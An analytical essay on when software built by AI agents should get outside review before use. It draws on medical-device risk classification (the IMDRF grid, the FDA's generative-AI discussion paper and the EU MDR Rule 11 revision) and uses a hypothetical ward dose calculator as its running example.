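# Deciding when AI-built tools need formal review, with lessons from medical software

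## What a review threshold is and what AI agents build

A review threshold is the point at which someone other than the builder must examine a tool before people use it. Such thresholds matter more now that AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and work through a task in many steps, write so much software. An agent-built tool is software that an agent wrote, wholly or mostly, and that people or other agents then use. Much of this software reaches its users without formal review. Medical-device regulators have long faced a similar problem with ordinary software. They sort it into tiers by risk and examine the highest-risk tier most closely.

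In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a nurse asks an agent for a dose calculator one morning. The agent writes a small web page, and it gives the right results when the nurse tries a few doses with known answers. A colleague asks for the link. By evening the whole ward is using the calculator, including for children, whom the nurse never had in mind. Who should have checked it, and when?

Clinicians already build tools like this. In *Vibe coding for clinicians*, Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) describe a calculator for eye clinics that works out the weeks and days since a patient's last injection. ("Vibe coding" means making software by describing it to a language model in plain words.) The calculator took less than fifteen minutes to make and saves about 30 seconds per patient. They propose three tiers of review. For a personal tool with no patient data and no effect on clinical decisions,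 the builder's own testing is enough. For a team's workflow tool, a second person should review the logic and a named person should maintain the tool. Anything that faces patients, handles identifiable data or could directly influence a clinical decision needs formal validation and institutional review before real use.

Under that scheme, the nurse's calculator needed institutional review before it was used for its first patient. Ong and colleagues put their own injection calculator in the lowest tier because only its developer uses it and it does simple arithmetic. That placement is debatable because the clinician uses the interval to decide when the next injection is due. It is also an example of self-classification, in which a tool's maker decides its tier.

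### What agents build, and how much of it

One-off scripts are the hardest to count because most are discarded after use. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that code and technical work, such as apps and scripts, was the main output of about a sixth of conversations in its Claude chat and Cowork products. That share excludes Claude Code, the company's dedicated coding agent.

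Skills last longer. A skill is a reusable folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) counted 31,132 unique skills on two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after skills arrived in Claude Code. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites two separate crawls of a single marketplace, which found 15,082 listings in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports the largest total, 2,014,000, with additions peaking at 33,692 on 7 April 2026. These counts do not form a consistent series, partly because the largest combines several sources and counts a skill again when it appears in more than one. All the counts also include skills that people wrote by hand.

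Connectors link agents to outside software. Most follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server gives an agent tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending an email. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) found 124,267 unique servers across 17 marketplaces and extracted 1,328,233 tools from their source code. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found 78,302 candidate servers in June 2026, but it has not yet measured how many are real servers.

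Neither count separates agents' work from people's. The best evidence on authorship comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein searched the public records of 19,388 servers for traces of AI coding agents, such as a credit line in the change history or an agent's configuration file. Looking only at each project's first month, Stein found traces in 28% of servers. Among newly created servers, the share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The method misses agents that left no trace, so it understates AI help. It also counts a server if it finds a single trace, which doesn't show that an agent wrote most of the code. The steep rise is stronger evidence than the share in any one month.

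Estimates of what the connectors are for depend on how they are classified. Stein assigned 67% of tools to software and IT work, while Tang and colleagues found that 85% serve other domains, including finance, media and healthcare. The two shares are not directly comparable because Stein sorted tools by the occupational task they support, while Tang's team sorted a much larger collection by the operation each tool performs. Rare cases matter more than either share for a review threshold. Stein found servers for medication management and tax filing, and counted 1,578 servers able to execute payments in February 2026, up from 47 in January 2025.

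Among the things AI agents build, small applications are the closest to the nurse's calculator. Lovable, a Swedish company, lets people build web applications by describing them. According to a customer case study from Anthropic, whose models Lovable uses, people have built more than 50 million projects with it and start over 200,000 new ones a day. Many of these are presumably abandoned experiments. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* reports that 80% of the people building on the platform describe their roles as non-technical, and that they make internal tools, inventory systems and HR platforms, among other things. The Next Web points out that the report's data, which run from January 2025 to May 2026, are self-reported and unaudited.

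In *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps*, Blashki (2025) describes making ten working apps without writing any code. In *Vibe Coding in Production*, Basgen and Frain (2026) argue that university staff who know a campus problem should build the software for it themselves, in sixty hours, when it would never have reached the top of the project list.

Reviewing all of this is not feasible. Even a very shallow review, at ten minutes for each of Lovable's 200,000 daily projects, would require more than 4,000 full-time reviewers, and Lovable is only one platform.

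### ToolMaker: agents that build tools for agents

In the ward case, a person asked for the calculator and tried it. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, ToolMaker, that removes most of that involvement. It turns the code that scientists publish with their papers into a function that another agent can call.

The person who wants a tool gives ToolMaker a short description of the task, the address of the code repository, and a list of inputs with an example value for each. An agent then installs the code and its dependencies inside a container, a sealed-off software environment. ToolMaker records each change so that another machine can rebuild the same environment. Next it explores the repository, plans the work, writes a Python function and runs it on the example input. The language model judges whether the result is plausible and checks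 for signs of an error. If the run looks wrong, an agent investigates the cause and the model rewrites the function. ToolMaker returns the container to its freshly installed state, records a summary of the failed attempt, and repeats the loop until the model rates a run as successful.

The researchers tested ToolMaker on 15 tasks. Six came from pathology, two from radiology and two from omics, the large-scale study of molecules such as genes and proteins; the other five included 3D vision and language processing. One task was to train a model to predict a biomarker from images of tissue slides, which ToolMaker got right after nine rounds of correction. For each task, the researchers held back two or three test runs with new inputs, and they counted a tool as correct only if it passed every automated check on all of them. There were 124 checks across the 15 tasks. ToolMaker got 12 tools right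 (80%), at an average cost of $0.94 per tool. OpenHands, a general software-engineering agent using the same model, got three right.

One failure relevant to review involved a tool for predicting protein structure. It passed two of its three test runs but failed the third, which used a sequence with a masked position. The example input had no masked position. When the researchers added one and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. ToolMaker's own check had covered only the kind of input in the example, much as the nurse's few known doses covered adults but no children.

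The 80% is a success rate on jobs known to be possible, because the researchers chose only repositories that they had managed to install and use themselves. The sample of 15 is also small. However, the figure may understate what current agents can do, since the model was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and agents have improved a great deal since. Wölflein and colleagues caution that passing the tests does not guarantee correct results in real use, and that clinical research would need further validation by experts in the field.

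### How device regulation sorts software

Under medical device law, qualification first determines whether a piece of software is a medical device, and classification then determines its risk class. Both depend mostly on the intended purpose, which is the use the maker states for the product (called "intended use" in US law).

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, supplied much of the shared vocabulary. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) defines software as a medical device (SaMD) as software that has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, and is not part of a hardware device. A phone app can therefore qualify, unlike a hospital's payroll system. The nurse's dose calculator seems to qualify easily, since it is used only in treatment.

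Whether an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes it up, is regulated as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, scribes intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions fall under device regulation. One scribe can therefore be regulated as a device while another with the same speech recognition is not.

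Review varies by device class and country. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does most of it. Makers of most low-risk devices submit nothing before sale. The maker of a typical moderate-risk device files a notification arguing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical evidence. The European Union has no central agency that approves devices. Governments designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to review all but the lowest class. A notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines technical documentation before the device goes on sale. Makers of most lowest-class devices declare themselves that their devices meet the rules.

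Regulators grade their scrutiny in this way because the products differ so much. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the MHRA (2025), describes healthcare AI as a large range of products in many settings, with varying levels of risk. A single standard strict enough for software that guides cancer treatment would require far too much paperwork for a medication reminder. IMDRF lists sixteen aspects of software and its setting that can affect the danger to patients, from the fragility of the patient to the user's ability to notice a wrong output. It sorts software by only two: the significance of the information, meaning how directly the output leads to action, and how serious the patient's condition is. The FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* shows them as a grid with four categories. The maker can state both factors when describing the product's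 intended use, so a regulator can categorize the product without first examining how it works.

### The two errors

A review threshold can let a dangerous tool through or delay a harmless one. On the ward, a dangerous dose calculator could lead to a child getting an adult's dose. If review delays a sound calculator, nurses keep working out doses by hand and may make mistakes.

The first error is far easier to see because it can lead to an injured patient and an inquiry. Nobody opens an inquiry when a tool never reaches staff, even though they lose its benefits. The eye-clinic calculator saves 30 seconds per patient, so an eight-hour review would take as much staff time as the tool saves over 960 patients. That much review may be justified for a dose calculator, but it seems excessive for a tool that counts the weeks between two dates.

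Strict review rules can also cause dangerous tools to go unreviewed, which is the error they are meant to prevent. Ong and colleagues warn of "shadow IT", tools that staff use without institutional oversight. If review takes months for every tool, some builders will stop submitting their tools, including dangerous ones.

An article in the Canadian magazine Healthy Debate (2025) argues against excess caution. Critics say that cheap clinician-built tools risk errors and legal liability. The article responds that open-source medical calculators once raised similar concerns, and many are now standard practice. The comparison has some force, but it relies on the calculators that survived, and people had years to find mistakes in those, compared with an afternoon for the ward's calculator.

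Raising or lowering a threshold mostly trades one error for the other. Reducing both requires criteria that separate dangerous tools from harmless ones more accurately, and the most useful lessons from device regulation are about such criteria.

### A tool without a declared purpose

The lesson applies only partly to agent-built tools. IMDRF defines intended use as the "objective intent of the manufacturer", as reflected in the manufacturer's specifications, instructions and other information. A device manufacturer writes that purpose down and answers for it, but an agent-built tool may have no declared purpose, or one that the agent wrote. The specification for the nurse's calculator is a sentence or two typed into a chat window, and the agent wrote any instructions it has. ToolMaker does require a task description, but that describes a computation, such as extracting features from an image,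 and need not mention a patient or a decision.

The agent also decides many details that nobody specified. Anthropic rated how much its model decided for itself in different kinds of work, and apps and websites were among the outputs where people left the most decisions to the model. The agent's purpose statement may accurately describe what the code does but still be a guess about what the tool is for.

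Declared purposes cause problems even when a product has a manufacturer. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop on how to tell medical from non-medical AI by the wording used to describe it, how manufacturers can support a stated purpose with evidence, and which real-world signals show early that a product's scope is growing. Software is prone to such growth because, as IMDRF noted in 2014, copies spread widely, often beyond the manufacturer's control.

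British guidance suggests that the hospital should have checked the calculator. In a notice on devices that health institutions make for themselves, the MHRA asks them to look first for a suitable existing product. If they build their own, it asks them to follow appropriate quality processes, keep clear records and tell patients. A hospital can do this only for tools it knows about, and nobody had told this hospital about the calculator on the ward.

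## Placing a tool in a tier by its output and the seriousness of the situation

If the hospital does learn about the dose calculator, someone there must decide how closely to examine it. IMDRF's 2014 framework (N12) starts from a "definition statement" in which the maker rates the significance of the output and the seriousness of the patient's situation, and lists the software's essential functions. The two ratings place the software in a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). The list of functions helps the maker manage later changes that could move the software to another category.

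The categories impose no legal duties. Each jurisdiction sets legal classes through its own rules, such as Rule 11 in the EU. IMDRF wrote in 2014 that aligning such rules with its framework would take further work.

### How people use the output

The highest level of significance, "treat or diagnose", covers output that leads to action immediately or soon. Treating includes delivering therapy through a connected device. Diagnosing includes screening for a disease and detecting it.

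At the middle level, software "drives clinical management", meaning its output guides the next test or treatment. It may help people use a medicine safely, predict the risk of a disease, or help a clinician make a diagnosis. Software that sorts patients by urgency or identifies early signs of disease also belongs at this level.

The lowest level is "inform", where the output triggers no immediate or near-term action. Software at this level may list treatment options, or gather information about a patient, a disease or a drug in one place.

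Two of IMDRF's examples, both about a skin lesion that may be cancerous, show the difference between diagnosing and driving clinical management. One program measures the lesion's structure and identifies the lesion as malignant or benign, which puts the program in category IV. The other is in category III because it takes pictures and tracks growth, and a clinician weighs these with other information to make the diagnosis. The disease is the same, so the categories differ only because of the role of the output.

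### How serious the situation is

A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. In such a situation, the disease is life-threatening or needs major treatment, and the user sometimes has too little time to think about the tool's output. The patients are fragile, as children may be, and the users are trained specialists. IMDRF does not say whether a situation must have all of these features to count as critical.

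In a serious situation, accuracy still matters a great deal, for example to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but the disease progresses at a moderate pace and is often curable. Treatment is not normally urgent, so the user has a chance to notice a wrong recommendation. The definition excludes fragile patients but allows both specialist and lay users.

Non-serious situations involve diseases that progress slowly and predictably and need only minor, usually noninvasive treatment. The people involved may not be patients.

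### The grid and its rules

| Situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

In the grid, each factor scores one point at its lowest level, two at the middle level and three at the highest. The category is the sum of the two scores minus two, except that software at the lowest level of both factors would score zero and belongs in category I. The two factors therefore count equally. Software that only informs in a critical situation is in category II, and so is software that diagnoses a non-serious condition. Misjudging one factor by one level changes the category by at most one.

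If a tool's definition statement covers several situations or conditions, IMDRF assigns the highest category that applies to any of them. One example is a program that combines test results to recommend diagnoses involving kidney function, cardiac risk and anaemia. Some of these conditions may be non-serious, but the serious ones put the whole program in category II.

If lay users use software in a serious situation without support from specialists, the situation counts as critical, which raises the category by one. Elsewhere in the document, IMDRF warns that users without enough skill may not question inaccurate output.

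A module keeps its own category inside a larger system. A store of blood pressure readings stays in category I even if a category III program reads from it. This spares the makers of simple components from having to meet the requirements of every system that uses them. But an error in the store can still corrupt the decision that the larger program supports. This weakness matters more for agent-built tools, because another agent may connect a tool to a system that the tool's builder doesn't know about.

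Finally, makers must reconsider the category whenever a change to the software alters the definition statement.

### Placing three tools, and the ward's calculator

The first tool analyses brain images from patients with acute stroke to distinguish a blocked blood vessel from a bleed. Doctors use the result immediately to decide whether to give clot-dissolving drugs, so the output serves to treat or diagnose. The situation is critical because stroke is life-threatening and needs urgent treatment. Together, the output and the situation place the tool in category IV.

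The second calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes from the carbohydrates they eat, their blood glucose before the meal and the physical activity they expect. IMDRF regards it as an aid to treatment, so it drives clinical management. IMDRF also rates the situation as serious, because treatment is not normally urgent, and these two ratings place the software in category II.

The third tool stores past blood pressure readings for a health professional to look at later. It triggers no immediate action, so it only informs. IMDRF again rates the situation as serious, which puts the tool in category I. A non-serious rating would have put it there too.

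The nurse's dose calculator helps staff use medicines safely, so it drives clinical management. If the patients are adults whose treatment is not urgent, the situation is serious and the calculator belongs in category II. Sick children are a fragile group, so using it for them makes the situation critical and puts the calculator in category III. The calculator therefore moved up a category between morning and evening, although its code had not changed. Under the framework, a change to its definition statement would have prompted a reassessment, but the nurse never wrote a definition statement.

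### Where the examples contradict the definitions

Some of N12's examples do not follow from its definitions. One program tries to anticipate asthma episodes by collecting symptom diaries and readings from a peak-flow meter, which measures how fast a person can breathe out. IMDRF puts it in category I as software that informs in a serious situation, reasoning that it only aggregates data and will not trigger prompt action. But helping to predict the risk of a condition counts as driving, which would put the program in category II. If patients rely on it without professional support, the lay-user rule raises it to III.

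Another program monitors elderly patients with multiple chronic conditions through wearable sensors. It identifies a fast heart rate and signs of respiratory infection, then alerts caregivers. IMDRF places this in category I too, with the same reasoning. But IMDRF lists identifying early signs of disease as an example of driving clinical management. It is hard to argue that these patients are not fragile, and the framework's definition of a serious situation excludes fragile patients, so this situation would be critical. Driving clinical management in a critical situation gives category III, two above the published answer. Even if the situation were only serious, the program would be in category II.

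These errors come from an overlap between two definitions. Software counts as driving clinical management mostly because of what it does, such as predicting risk or identifying early signs, and as informing it when no immediate action follows. A program that detects an early sign for a doctor to consider the following week fits both. The highest-category rule covers software used in several situations, but IMDRF gives no such rule for software that fits two levels of significance, so makers have some freedom to choose a category by how they describe their software.

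The seriousness of a situation can also be hard to rate. One program sends a ventilator patient's carbon dioxide level to a central database for further consideration. IMDRF rates the situation as serious, which puts the program in category I, but many people on ventilators would die without the machines. Rating the situation as critical would put the program in category II.

By contrast, IMDRF places sound therapy for tinnitus, a ringing in the ears, too high. It puts the therapy in category III because it rates the condition as serious. But it also describes the condition as one for which minor treatment is useful, which better fits its definition of non-serious and would put the therapy in category II.

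In the published tiers, the tinnitus program ranks above the insulin calculator, which seems backwards because too much insulin can kill within hours. N12 rates the seriousness of the patient's condition, and diabetes is usually not urgent. But a reviewer mostly needs to know how much harm a wrong output could do. The lay-user rule might fix this case, because people with diabetes often calculate their own doses, but it would not help with a calculator that only nurses use.

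Sometimes an inconsistency does not change a tool's category. IMDRF puts a program that scores the risk of stroke or heart disease in category II, citing the cell for informing clinical management in a critical situation. But the reasons IMDRF gives fit the cell for driving clinical management in a serious situation, which is also category II.

The examples show that the people who wrote the definitions had trouble applying them consistently. A ward manager with ten minutes to decide, or an agent categorizing a tool it has just built, could easily make the same mistakes. Choosing the higher level whenever two seem to fit would be a sensible precaution. The examples are one-sentence illustrations, so they do not prove that regulators have misplaced real products.

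### What the category leaves out

Many of IMDRF's sixteen safety aspects have no direct effect on the category. They include how transparent the inputs and methods are, how complex the clinical model is, how good the clinical evidence is and what platform the software runs on. IMDRF excluded them because a statement of intended use cannot capture them. It still considers them important, but leaves makers and users to deal with them once they know the category.

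A simple dosing formula that a pharmacist can check by hand gets the same category as a neural network that does the same job but may be impossible to inspect. The category therefore reflects how much depends on the output being right, with almost no regard for how likely it is to be wrong. This has the advantage that the category stays the same if the maker rewrites the software for the same purpose, but two tools in the same category may fail at very different rates.

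Who built the tool doesn't affect its category either. A dose calculator belongs in the same category whether an experienced team spent a year on it or an agent wrote it in an afternoon. A hospital that thinks agent-built tools fail more often would have to account for that separately.

### What the 2025 document adds

IMDRF published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81) in January 2025 as a supplement to N12. N81 leaves the 2014 grid in place and helps makers describe their software well enough for others to judge its risks. It covers more software than N12 does, including programs built into hardware such as an infusion pump. It gives no guidance on classification and is not meant to serve as a checklist.

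Its main practical contribution is a list of what a statement of intended use should contain:

- the medical purpose
- the disease or condition
- the patients
- the users
- the setting
- contraindications, meaning circumstances in which people should not use the software
- the software's function, including its inputs, its outputs and how they fit into the work of care

For the nurse's calculator, this would take perhaps half a page. The entry for patients would read "adults", and the contraindications could list children. If the page displayed that contraindication, a colleague about to use the calculator for a child would have had a warning.

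IMDRF also treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts, so a copy of the calculator for a children's ward is a new device that needs its own description. Makers should revisit the description when they update the software or its scope changes. According to the document, risk is hard to describe partly because of how quickly software can spread to more users and how much it can do on its own.

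### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It covers devices that contain generative AI, such as a chatbot that advises patients. An AI wrote the ward's calculator, but the calculator runs as ordinary code. The paper's way of ranking risk still applies to it, though some of the paper's other concerns, such as answers that vary from one run to the next, hardly do.

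Like N12, *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sets out two factors. The first is what the software does, with four levels: giving non-directive information, directing action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output, from limited to severe.

Lenz compares these factors to the probability and severity of harm, which makers already assess under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The match is only partial, because less supervision makes an error more likely to reach the patient but doesn't indicate how often the software makes errors.

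The second factor fixes the problem with N12's insulin example. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces several of the agency's examples. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, has lobbied for parts of the approach. Software that suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low, while software that advises someone how to adjust their basal insulin (the long-acting background dose) ranks high, even though it only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for stroke.

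The first factor also separates cases that N12 combines. N12's 2014 grid puts both software that delivers therapy by itself and software whose diagnosis a doctor reads under "treat or diagnose". The FDA's levels distinguish them by whether a person can still step in.

The paper suggests that a tool could move on this grid as its output becomes more directive. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA regards directiveness as a continuum. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also begin with general information and end with instructions, so Innolitics expects the agency to judge a chatbot by how its conversations realistically unfold.

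The user matters too. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients may be less able than professionals to tell whether an output is reliable. The FDA asks a similar question about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field, and N12's lay-user rule rests on much the same concern. Even an expert may be unable to check the results of some functions, such as the measurement, signal processing and laboratory tests that Hall Render mentions. For example, a doctor who sees a wrong potassium level on a screen may have no reason to doubt it.

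A tool that tells people whether to seek care delays treatment if it sends too few of them to hospital. If it sends too many, it wastes resources and causes anxiety, and over time people learn to ignore its advice. A developer therefore can't make such a tool safe simply by having it send everyone to the emergency department.

The agency is considering whether to test generative devices somewhat as medical trainees are tested. Makers would first run the finished device, not just the underlying model, through standard benchmarks. Innolitics lists weight-based dosing, unit conversion and implausible values among the proposed subjects, all of which would be good tests for the ward's calculator. Makers would then confirm the results under clinical conditions. They could run the device on past patient data, use it alongside normal care with its outputs hidden, or conduct a full prospective study.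 Riskier devices would need more evidence.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a tool is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed this in some cases, but says the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice.

The FDA's discussion paper offers a way to rank tools by risk but sets no point at which review begins. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency does not say which generative functions count as devices, how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to the existing legal classes. The FDA also proposes no separate framework for agentic systems, though it asks whether they need extra evaluation.

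### What the comments said

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is one of the more detailed responses. The Chamber represents device makers, AI model developers and healthcare systems, so many of its members would bear the cost of stricter rules.

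The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two factors but finds the line between non-directive and action-directing information unclear. It argues that without objective criteria, makers may describe similar devices differently and reviewers will have no common standard. It asks for worked examples from several fields of medicine. N12 supports the complaint, since its definitions were not clear enough even for its own examples. This also suggests that the FDA should have people who did not write the criteria test them before it publishes any examples.

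The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's second concern is that if a small difference in how a maker describes a device leads to a much heavier burden, makers will design around the grid's boundaries instead of reducing the risk. It therefore wants requirements to rise gradually, and wants the grid to guide evidence and risk management without deciding a device's legal class. Gradual requirements would weaken the incentive to stay just below a line, but they can't remove it entirely, because a tool still either gets an outside review or doesn't.

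The Chamber also objects to treating every patient-facing tool as riskier. It points out that a tool that collects information for a patient's next appointment is very different from one that recommends changing a medication now. It would instead consider how a tool's output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output first. This is a better test than who uses the tool, but the two will often give the same result, since a patient at home usually has no qualified person to review the output.

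Some of the disagreement is about who should answer for safety, whatever the tier. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The discussion paper expressly leaves that question open. Healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for how safe these devices are and how well they work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. That argument is of little use on the ward, because the nurse who made the dose calculator has never seen its code.

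## Attaching duties to each tier

Legal classes impose duties, unlike IMDRF's categories. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. All medical software must meet the same general safety and performance requirements, but its class determines who checks that it does.

### What the current rule requires

Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa by default, but is in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All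 other software is in class I.

If the hospital wanted to sell the nurse's calculator, it could not rely on the EU's exemption for devices that health institutions make for their own use. The calculator could not be in class I because it informs treatment decisions. A strict reader would put it in class III because a wrong dose can kill a child.

COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) summarises the requirements each class adds. COCIR is a European trade association for makers of medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT products. Makers certify class I software themselves, and a notified body reviews the rest. For class IIa and most class IIb devices, the notified body examines the technical documentation for a sample of a maker's devices. Higher classes bring more sampling and more frequent reports to the authorities. Class III normally also requires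 a clinical investigation, a study of the device in patients.

Makers need an outside organisation's approval to sell class IIa software, but not class I software. Moving up to class IIb mostly means more of the same scrutiny.

### How software left class I

The EU's earlier device directives had no rule written for software, and makers could place much of it in class I. Rule 11 changed this because almost all medical software informs some decision about diagnosis or treatment. Even a program that predicts migraine risk does so, though IMDRF treats the situation as non-serious. COCIR says the rule has "almost eliminated" class I software. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, also complains in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) that software is systematically placed in a higher class than its risk justifies. The Johner Institute, a consultancy that advises device makers,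 warns that the rule could further weaken Europe's capacity to innovate. All three work for or represent the companies that bear the cost.

The EU also increased the demand for reviews before it had enough reviewers. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), very few notified bodies were ready when the MDR took effect, which created bottlenecks. There are now 51. Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, or about 745 for each notified body. That ratio is only a rough guide to their workload, since some companies make only class I devices and some applicants are based outside Europe. About 90% of the companies are small or medium-sized.

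An official evaluation found that the rules had caused unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a paper for the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission adds that heavy requirements may lead smaller makers to withdraw devices or launch them late. These are effects of requiring too much, the less visible of the two errors.

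Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a 2010 survey of 204 device firms, most of them at an early stage. Bringing a moderate-risk device through the US FDA cost them $24 million on average and delayed its sale by ten months. For the highest-risk devices, the average cost was $75 million. European certificates have different prices, and a small program should cost less than these averages, but the figures show that cost can depend heavily on a device's class.

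### Software already on sale

The EU gave makers of existing devices extra time to comply with the MDR. If a maker had declared a program to be class I before May 2021 and the MDR moved it to a higher class, the maker can keep selling it until the end of 2028, subject to conditions. Other devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. Legislators extended the deadlines because they feared important devices would disappear from the market. The European Commission now describes the extensions as a short-term solution that left the underlying problems in place.

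One condition of the extension is that the maker must not significantly change the device's design or intended purpose. This suits surgical instruments better than software, which makers expect to keep improving. Small bug fixes are allowed, but a maker who replaces a program's algorithm may lose the extension and have to wait for a notified body to review it. The old version can stay on sale, even though no outsider has reviewed it. A hospital that introduces a review threshold will face a similar problem with calculators already in use on its wards, because staff will have a reason not to fix a faulty one if only changed tools need review.

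### The Commission's rewrite

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad reform of the MDR, including a new Rule 11. The proposal's explanatory memorandum lists software among the products that would move to lower risk classes. Nada Alkhayat, a Commission policy officer, said at a conference that the Commission wanted to follow the IMDRF grid and avoid putting software with limited impact on patients in higher risk classes (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

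The new rule starts from class I. It covers software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves a medical purpose such as diagnosis, treatment, monitoring or prediction. Three clauses then move software into higher classes:

- **Class III:** the output is for a critical situation, with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration.
- **Class IIb:** the output is for a serious situation, with a risk of causing serious deterioration or surgery. Software that drives clinical management in a critical situation also belongs here.
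- **Class IIa:** the output is for a non-serious situation, drives clinical management in a serious one, or informs it in a critical or serious one.

COCIR objects to several of these phrases. It argues that "confers a clinical benefit" could include accessories that control hardware, even though another rule already covers them. The phrase "risk of causing" leaves open whether the risk comes from the output, the disease, the situation or what somebody does next. Software usually harms people indirectly, through a decision someone makes or fails to make, so a broad reading of that phrase could put a program in a high class because of a very unlikely chain of events.

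### Would anything be left in class I?

COCIR's most serious objection is that nothing seems to remain for class I, because the class IIa clause includes software for non-serious situations and the other clauses cover serious and critical ones. A maker can't choose the most convenient clause, because under the MDR the highest applicable class prevails.

A trade association has an interest in making the proposal look strict, but Borrás reaches the same conclusion in *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, a legal commentary in the Solicitors Journal. Borrás writes that the amendments largely confirm the industry's existing belief that almost all medical software is at least class IIa.

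Comparing the text with IMDRF's 2014 grid supports them. Three of the grid's nine cells are in category I: software that informs in a serious situation, and software that drives or informs in a non-serious one. The proposed clause for class IIa names software that informs in a serious situation, and the words "in a non-serious situation" cover the other two cells.

There is a more generous reading. Each clause begins with a situation, and the clauses for classes IIb and IIa then mention driving or informing separately. Perhaps the opening words of each clause are meant to cover only software that treats or diagnoses. The rule would then produce this grid:

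| Situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I | I |

This reading fits the Commission's stated aim and explains why the drafters mentioned driving and informing. On the literal reading, software that only informs doctors in a critical situation could fall into class III, so its separate place in class IIa would serve little purpose.

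However, the words "treat or diagnose" do not appear in the proposed clauses, and makers can't rely on words that are missing from a law. Alkhayat said that it was "very complicated" to turn a matrix into legal language and invited suggestions, and a simple one would be to add the missing words. Even then, only two cells would be in class I, one fewer than IMDRF has in category I. The claim that the rewrite would return much software to class I is therefore wrong as the clauses are written, and would still be weak if they were read as including those words.

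The Commission could still be right that some software would move to a lower class. The current rule can put software in class III, the highest class, if it drives decisions that could cause death in a critical situation. The generous reading of the new rule would put that software in class IIb. But few products may benefit. COCIR found only three class III software items in Eudamed, the EU's device database. All three program implanted nerve stimulators, and they are in class III because of the implants. The count may be incomplete because it dates from April 2026, a month before several parts of the database were due to become mandatory.

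Other parts of the reform would probably matter more to makers of simple software, because they would make class IIa less burdensome while leaving the line between classes I and IIa roughly where it is. A notified body would examine the documentation of one representative device for a whole group or category. It could hold some audits remotely and, where there were no safety issues, audit every two years. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and very small and small companies would pay lower fees. A maker could also agree on a plan for future changes with the notified body and then make them without seeking approval each time.

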